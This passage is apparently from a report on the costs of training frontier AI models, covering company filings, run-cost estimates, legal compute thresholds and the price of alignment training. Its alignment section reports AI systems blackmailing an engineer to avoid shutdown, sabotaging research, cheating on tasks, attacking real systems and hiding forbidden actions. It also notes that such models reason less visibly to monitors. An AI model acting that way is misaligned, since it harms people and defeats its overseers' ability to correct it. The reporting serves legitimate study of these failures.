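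The filing also describes payments that Anthropic has promised to make. The October version left the total blank, and journalists who added up different sets of contracts got different answers. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, got $542 billion to $567 billion. Tully got $630 billion and reported that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent of it. The November amendment gives a total of $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of that is due in the twelve months after September 2026, about half of the total is due before 2031, and almost all the rest is due by 2045.

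These commitments resemble an acquisition cost, since they show how much money a company needs to secure its capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, nearly fifty times the $800 million that Cottier and colleagues estimated for GPT-4's cluster. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. At the middle of that range, the company would raise about $59 billion before fees, less than the portion of its commitments due within a year.

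Anthropic had a net loss of $104.0 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94.3 billion of that came from changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar financing, so the net loss is useless as a measure of training costs. The operating loss was $1.3 billion.

### OpenAI's accounts

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified his reporting. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives OpenAI's revenue as $13.07 billion, its costs as $34 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. The net loss of $60.4 billion again consists largely of changes in the value of financial instruments.

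Close to half of the $34 billion, or roughly $17 billion, went to Microsoft. This is only a rough guide to OpenAI's spending on computing, because OpenAI also bought computing from other companies and paid Microsoft both a share of its revenue and fees for chips. For 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing.

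### Training and inference in the accounts

Anthropic's expense line combines the cost of developing models with the cost of running them. Sacra warns that the ratio of revenue to computing costs is therefore not a gross margin, which would count only the cost of supplying customers. The two costs are also hard to separate. Forlini describes software that Anthropic built to assign work to different chips across several cloud companies, so Anthropic may use the same rented capacity to train a model one day and serve users the next.

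MiniMax's and Z.ai's documents do allow a split. Epoch AI used them to break down each company's spending and added an estimate for Anthropic.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | $4,100 million | $142 million | $183 million |
| Inference computing | $2,700 million | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | $2,900 million, including other costs | $48 million | $72 million |
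| Other | – | $86 million | $48 million |
| Total | $9,700 million | $314 million | $312 million |

The Anthropic column is less reliable than the other two. It comes from The Information's December 2025 report on the company's projections for the year. The Information put training spending at $4.1 billion, which Epoch AI took to mean all research computing. Epoch AI inferred the $2.7 billion for inference from a reported gross margin of 40 per cent on $4.5 billion of revenue.

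The first two rows of Anthropic's quarterly table, from the filing, add up to about $7.4 billion of computing in 2025, compared with $6.8 billion in Epoch AI's breakdown. Revenue was $4.585 billion, almost exactly as projected. Epoch AI's total is therefore about right, but the filing gives computing as a single line, so it cannot be used to check whether 60 per cent of that total went on training.

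The split has also changed since then. At a gross margin of 40 per cent, serving customers in the second quarter of 2026 would have cost $6.9 billion, more than Anthropic's total spending on computing. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, points to a margin of 85 per cent. If that is the share of revenue left after paying for the computing that served customers, that computing cost about $1.7 billion in the quarter, and the other $3.8 billion went on research, training and free use. If the margin covers only some products or leaves out some costs, more of the money went on serving users.

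In the Chinese companies' accounts, staff made up 25 per cent of combined spending on staff and research computing at MiniMax and 28 per cent at Z.ai. Cottier and colleagues had estimated that staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of development costs for four earlier models. The MiniMax and Z.ai figures would be lower still if they counted only researchers, since they include people in sales and administration.

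Each of these totals covers many models and research for future ones, and several include inference, so none is the price of a single model. Dividing a total by the number of models would not give that price either, because some products share a training run. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 use the same underlying model with different safeguards. A better method is to apply Denain and Wu's shares, 9.6 to 22.6 per cent, to Anthropic's reported training budget of $4.1 billion. This puts the combined cost of all its final runs in 2025 at between $0.4 billion and $0.9 billion, assuming that Anthropic divides its budget much as the other three companies do.

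### The billion-dollar forecasts

In April 2024, Amodei told the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein that models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and that the cost would move towards $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. He did not say which expenses these figures included. Soon afterwards, Cottier and colleagues forecast that the amortised cost of the largest final training runs would exceed $1 billion by the start of 2027 if the trend continued.

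No published estimate for a single training run has reached $1 billion. The highest is $490 million for Grok 4, with a margin of error that extends to about $1.5 billion. If costs kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the most expensive run passed $1 billion in about May 2026.

At least one training run probably cost more than $1 billion in 2026, so Cottier and colleagues' forecast was probably right or a little cautious. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing in the first nine months of the year. If half of that went on research, and final runs took 9.6 to 22.6 per cent of the research money, those runs cost between $0.9 billion and $2.1 billion in total. The same assumptions applied to OpenAI's $50 billion give $2.4 billion to $5.7 billion for the year. But these estimates depend on a guess about how the two companies divide their computing, and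 neither has disclosed the cost of a run.

Amodei's forecast was too high if he meant final runs. By Epoch AI's estimate, all of OpenAI's final runs for 2024 cost about half of the $1 billion he gave for one model, and his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions. GPT-4.5 is the run most likely to have cost close to $1 billion, but only if its cost was near the top of its estimated range. A $10 billion run in 2026 would have cost more than all of OpenAI's final runs that year, based on the estimates above.

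His figures were more accurate if he meant the cost of developing a model. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, so a major model could well have cost $1 billion, including its experiments. If he meant the cost of buying a cluster, his figures were, if anything, too low. GPT-4's cluster had already cost an estimated $800 million, and by 2026 companies were building data centres for tens of billions of dollars.

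### Cost and computation in law

A vague definition of cost matters more in a law than in a forecast because it can determine which companies have to comply. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill used the cloud-price cost, based on average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training.

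GPT-4 shows why that choice mattered. Altman said it had cost more than $100 million, but the estimated cloud price of its final run is $78 million, which is below the bill's limit. Llama 3.1 405B could have fallen on either side of that limit, since estimates of its cost run from $62 million to $170 million. The bill would have exempted it anyway, because Meta reported only 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its pretraining.

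Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. New York's legislature included a similar $100 million test in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, she and legislators agreed on amendments that replaced the cost test with tests of computation and revenue.

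| Law | Main test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million at cloud prices | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the strictest duties for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
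| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | These rules have applied since August 2025 |

Revenue is easier to establish than the cost of a training run because companies already report it in their accounts. Using revenue as a legal threshold also changes which companies have to comply. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in nine months and Z.ai $27 million in six, so at that size neither would face SB 53's strictest duties, however much computation it used.

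Counting operations avoids arguments about rental prices and depreciation, but a law still has to specify which operations count. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The EU AI Act also includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which Denain and Wu treat as research rather than as part of the final run. A project's total computation can therefore be higher under the law than in a cost estimate.

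This can matter for models close to a threshold. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations by the six-operation rule, just under the European limit. The rule omits attention computation, which came to about 13 per cent for V3. Even 4 per cent would put V4-Pro over the limit, without counting any post-training or synthetic data.

The cost of reaching a computation threshold also falls each year. On the chip from the first section's example, at 40 per cent utilisation and $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $139 million and 10²⁵ about $14 million. If the computation that a dollar buys keeps growing by 1.49 times a year, 10²⁶ operations will cost less than $100 million within a year, and the law will cover developers with steadily smaller budgets unless legislators raise the threshold. By contrast, a fixed dollar threshold lets a developer do more computation each year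 before reaching it. SB 1047 required a model to exceed both limits, so as computing became cheaper, the $100 million test would increasingly have determined which models it covered.

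## 2025 to 2026: Whether alignment can stay cheap

In their accounts, companies do not separate spending on post-training, which includes most alignment work, from other research spending. In 2022, InstructGPT's post-training took less than 2 per cent of the computation used for pretraining, but post-training has grown so much since then that this figure is out of date. This growth makes alignment more expensive only if the extra money is spent on alignment.

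### How post-training grew

At the start of 2025, Nathan Lambert, who had earlier estimated the cost of Llama 2's human data, guessed what Meta had spent on post-training for three generations of Llama. His guesses, published in Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* (2025), are based mainly on team size and the price of data, and also include the cost of computation.

| Models | Lambert's guess | What Meta did |
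|---|---|---|
| First LLaMA, early 2023 | Far below $1 million | Fine-tuning on instructions only |
| Llama 2, mid-2023 | $10–20 million | 1.4 million human comparisons, RLHF and safety work |
| Llama 3.1, mid-2024 | More than $50 million | A similar amount of human data, larger models and a team of about 200 |

Two hundred people at $250,000 each would cost $50 million a year, so the last figure is easy to believe, and Lambert thought the true one could be much higher. Renting the chips to pretrain the largest Llama 3.1 model would have cost $62 million to $93 million. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because only Lambert's includes salaries.

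Computation for post-training grew later than spending on people and data. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, most models until recently took about 100 times as much computation in pretraining as in post-training. For GPT-4.5, that meant around $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Tripling the computation for post-training then helped at least as much as tripling it for pretraining, and a developer could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. Lambert guessed that post-training could account for 40 per cent or more of the computation behind a model like o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

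DeepSeek's post-training for V3 took only 0.2 per cent as many chip-hours as pretraining, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. A year later, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) put the post-training budget at more than 10 per cent of the pretraining cost. If that pretraining cost was the $5.3 million for V3, DeepSeek spent at least $530,000 on V3.2's post-training, over fifty times the $10,000 it had reported for V3. DeepSeek may also have counted V3.2's further pretraining on about 946 billion tokens. At V3's rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, that would add $340,000 to the pretraining cost and only $34,000 to the minimum for post-training.

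xAI went further with Grok 4. When it released the model in July 2025, it described the reinforcement learning as running at the scale of pretraining. If the two stages took equal chip time, post-training accounted for about $245 million of the $490 million that Epoch AI estimates for the whole run.

### What the money buys

Most of this spending goes toward making models more capable. For V3.2, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and three kinds of work with software tools, each with a large amount of reinforcement learning. It then used their answers to train the final model. For tool use alone, it generated more than 1,800 practice environments and 85,000 prompts.

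In the last stage of training, DeepSeek combined reasoning, tool use and alignment with human preferences in one round of reinforcement learning, because a model trained on them one after another tends to lose what it learned earlier. Fixed rules scored the reasoning and tool tasks, and a reward model scored general answers against criteria written for each prompt. DeepSeek has not published the chip-hours for this stage, and even that figure would not show how much of the work was alignment. No leading developer publishes what it spends on alignment alone.

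Spending on human data is also a poor measure of the price of alignment, because developers buy much of this data to teach reasoning, which requires experts and answers that a program can check. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, a newsletter post by ddkang, argues that post-training data from people probably costs more than computation. It cites the revenue of the data-labelling company Scale AI, which was about $870 million in 2024 and which the company expected to reach $2 billion in 2025.

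Prices for ordinary preference data have fallen. According to Interconnects, one comparison costs $5 to $20 from a person and less than a cent from a model. At those prices, Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would cost $7 million to $28 million from people and less than $14,000 from a model. Lambert found that replacing people with models worked only once models had reached GPT-4's level, and the leading developers still use people for parts of the process.

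Finding a good recipe is harder to make cheap. Manning's *Practical Issues*, an appendix to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that developing a post-training recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the computation of the last few runs. Cottier and colleagues use a much smaller multiple, 1.2 to 4, for a whole model. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, ran thousands of experiments and evaluations on models with about 7 billion parameters before settling on the recipe for its open model Tülu 3. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, puts the total cost above $1 million, even though Ai2 bought no human data.

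### Training Claude to explain its reasons

The best-documented recent case of inexpensive alignment training comes from Anthropic. In 2025, the company tested models from several developers in fictional dilemmas and found that they sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train out this behavior.

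They first looked for the cause. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was conversations, but in the dilemmas the model acted on its own with software tools. They concluded that a model in an unfamiliar setting behaves the way pretraining taught it to expect an AI to behave, and the pretraining data includes plenty of fiction in which AIs turn on people. One piece of evidence was that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

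They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples. The table shows how often each version took the unethical option, averaged over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Claude declines the unethical option in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, but Claude also reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
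| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The first set had surprisingly little effect, although every example showed the right behaviour in a situation much like the test. To get the reasoning in the second set, Kutasov and colleagues added an instruction to the system prompt, such as a statement that Claude strongly opposes deception, while Claude wrote its answers. They deleted the instruction before training so that the model would learn to reason this way without it.

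The advice examples are less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. To make each example, Claude wrote a situation, improved it, drafted an answer and then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. A model trained on examples without the final rewrite still misbehaved 19 per cent of the time.

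Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test did not improve the audit results, while the model trained on 3 million tokens of advice did best overall. Production models showed a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. A developer that trains on its own test may therefore stop detecting a fault that the model still has.

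Another method uses documents instead of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues had a language model write articles about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then trained a base model on them before the usual fine-tuning. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though none of the stories was about blackmail. Documents also taught the constitution's content better than question-and-answer training on the same information. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model learns facts from documents, whereas a conversation full of unfamiliar claims may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

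All this took very little computation. Anthropic does not publish the size of Sonnet 4, but for a model with 100 billion parameters, on the chip from the first section's example, a pass through 3 million tokens takes 1.25 chip-hours and costs $2.50. A pass through the 85-million-token set costs about $71. Writing the advice examples would have cost around $225 at an assumed $15 per million tokens, if Claude wrote five tokens for each one that Anthropic kept. The researchers' time would have cost much more. The study lists eleven researchers, and if each spent a fifth of a year on it, at an assumed $500,000 a year including shares, the total would be $1.1 million.

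Kutasov and colleagues caution that they worked mostly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and that a score near zero on their scenarios doesn't show what a model would do in others. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its reinforcement learning rewards cheating.

### Changing what the model reads in pretraining

If models pick up bad expectations from pretraining, developers could change the pretraining text. Korbak and colleagues tried this in 2023, and their best method, which labelled passages as good or bad, reduced unwanted output by up to a factor of ten. It adds little computation, since a program scores the text once and the labels add few tokens. But the models had only 124 million parameters and trained on about 3.3 billion tokens, and the study targeted faults that a program can detect, such as toxic language, personal information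 and badly formatted code.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues combined several such changes in *Safety Pretraining* in 2025, using a model of 1.7 billion parameters. They filtered the text, labelled harmful passages, and had a language model rewrite harmful web pages as safer, more informative ones. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.8 to 8.4 per cent, with no loss on general tests. The rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens, which would cost $100,000 at $1 per million tokens, while pretraining a model of this size on a trillion tokens costs only about $14,000. The same text would add very little to the cost of a frontier model, and a developer could reuse it. However, a low rate of harmful answers does not show that a model would behave well as an agent acting on its own.

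*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, also from 2025, removed knowledge instead of trying to shape behaviour. They filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on about 550 billion tokens. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation. The models kept their other abilities and resisted relearning the removed knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool. Filtering also can't make a model honest, because honesty doesn't come from any particular set of documents.

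The computation needed to filter training text depends on the amount of text and hardly at all on the size of the model trained on it. A filter that adds 1 per cent to the computation for training a 6.9-billion-parameter model would add about 0.07 per cent for a 100-billion-parameter model trained on the same text.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues applied the idea to behaviour again in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), also using 6.9-billion-parameter models. They added synthetic documents in which an AI faces a choice and takes either the good or the bad option. According to OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, models trained on the good documents chose the aligned action about 75 per cent of the time in multiple-choice questions about similar situations, compared with about 60 per cent for models trained on the bad ones. Because the questions resembled the documents, the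 study could not establish how the models would behave when doing real work.

### Whether the effects last

OpenAI tested that in a March 2026 study whose first author, Tomek Korbak, had also led the 2023 work. OpenAI took a model about the size of its o4-mini after ordinary pretraining and trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents (about 340 million tokens), a second on as many bad ones, and a third on neither. Training at this point, between pretraining and post-training, is called midtraining. All three copies then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

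On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order but differed less than in the original study. On seven tests of chat behaviour, the copies trained on good and bad documents mostly had similar results. The copy trained on good documents did better on blackmail, while the one trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. In tests where the model worked as an agent, including programming tasks it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

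Surprisingly, models trained on either set of documents scored at least as well on every chat test as models trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on text about any kind of misbehaviour makes the subject more prominent to the model, which might then learn good behaviour more easily from reinforcement learning. It also says that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that midtraining may come too late.

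These results may not conflict with Anthropic's, because the two experiments used reinforcement learning for different purposes. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effect of their documents survived reinforcement learning and that the model kept improving, but their reinforcement learning trained the model to be harmless, as the documents did. OpenAI's trained only ability, which is where developers now spend most of their post-training money. It is still unknown whether the effect of a few million dollars' worth of documents can survive a few hundred million dollars' worth of ability training.

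The documents may work mainly by changing what a model learns from later alignment training, a step OpenAI left out. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a written specification of how the model should behave, then fine-tuned them for alignment. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification their documents discussed. The method also substantially reduced misbehaviour like blackmail.

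Anthropic's staff are not confident that the problem is under control. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5. Lindsey also mentioned recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's assessment is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that the effects of training on the most obvious data hardly carried over to other situations, and that it took many attempts to find data that worked better.

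Checking whether the training worked is also becoming harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so developers can learn less from reading what it writes. Anthropic's interpretability team is now developing methods that inspect the model's activations directly. The cost of alignment includes this monitoring along with the training, and a developer has to pay for it as long as the model is in use.

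Finding methods that carry over may itself get cheaper. Anthropic set AI agents to find training fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure. For deception, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers, still worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and held up in a separate audit that used long conversations. If agents can do this reliably, they would reduce spending on researchers' time, which was by far the largest item in the estimate for *Teaching Claude Why*, though they would still need chips for their experiments.

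### Adding to a run and repeating one

A developer about to train its next model will pay for pretraining anyway, so the relevant cost of a change is what it adds to that run. People who call retraining too expensive are usually thinking of a model that already exists. Suppose a run costs $400 million and uses 30 trillion tokens.

| What the developer does | Computing cost |
|---|---|
| Trains the finished base model on 340 million tokens of documents | About $4,500 |
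| Adds documents equal to 1 per cent of the tokens before the run starts | $4 million |
| Goes back to a copy saved nine-tenths of the way through and repeats the rest | $40 million |
| Repeats the whole run | $400 million |

The $4 million is an upper estimate. If the new documents replace ordinary text, the run takes no more computation than before, though producing the 300 billion tokens would still cost about $300,000 at $1 per million. Repeating the run costs more than the table shows, because the developer could have used those months on the cluster to train a newer model.

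On these numbers, adding the documents pays for itself if it lowers the chance of having to repeat the run by one percentage point. This calculation leaves out post-training, which a developer that finds a fault will nearly always try first, repeating the run only if nothing else works. The developer will therefore usually judge the documents by whether they make post-training work better.

Changing the pretraining text might also damage the model, and the developer might not notice until it has spent the money on training. If the chance of that is 1 per cent, the expected loss is another $4 million, as much as the change itself costs. Developers can test a change on small models first, but OpenAI's experiment suggests that effects seen in small models may fade in larger ones with more reinforcement learning. OpenAI studied midtraining partly because it considers the risks there easier to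 reduce than in pretraining. If midtraining goes wrong, the developer still has the base model and has lost very little.

The argument for avoiding retraining therefore holds only for some purposes. Solaiman and Dennison were right that nobody could train a separate GPT-3 from scratch for every society, and the same goes for values that change between one model and the next. The argument also holds against repeating a run to correct a fault that fine-tuning can fix. But it gives a developer no reason to leave its next model's pretraining text unchanged, because changing the text adds 1 per cent or less to the cost of the run. The developer's constraint is timing. If it discovers a fault a week after pretraining ends, it has to rely on post-training until the next run, however cheap the change would have been a few months earlier.

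### Who can change a pretraining run

Researchers outside the large companies can reply that this is of little use to them. They can seldom influence what goes into a frontier model's pretraining, so they cannot choose to spend the extra 1 per cent. They can fine-tune or steer a model whose weights are public, prompt one whose weights are private, or pretrain a model of their own.

The last of these is cheaper than it sounds. By the six-operation rule, training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens takes 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, which costs about $32,000 at the first section's rates. Comparing five versions of the training text would cost about $160,000, excluding failed runs and staff. That is a large sum for a university group, but it is a thousandth of what many frontier runs cost, and the group can learn things about pretraining that it couldn't learn by fine-tuning someone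 else's model.

Outsiders can also publish data for developers to try. Tice and colleagues released their documents, and within months OpenAI was testing them on a much larger scale. The forum post *Claude is now alignment pretrained* lists papers and essays that proposed similar ideas before Anthropic described its own use of such fiction, although the order of publication doesn't prove that Anthropic got the idea from them. The post's title slightly overstates what was done, since the experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* trained base models on the documents after pretraining had finished.

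A published dataset helps only if a developer uses it, and outsiders usually can't find out whether one did. Someone who needs to change an open model's behaviour this month has only the finished weights. Pretraining the model again would cost them the full price, so LoRA, DPO and steering remain the practical choices.
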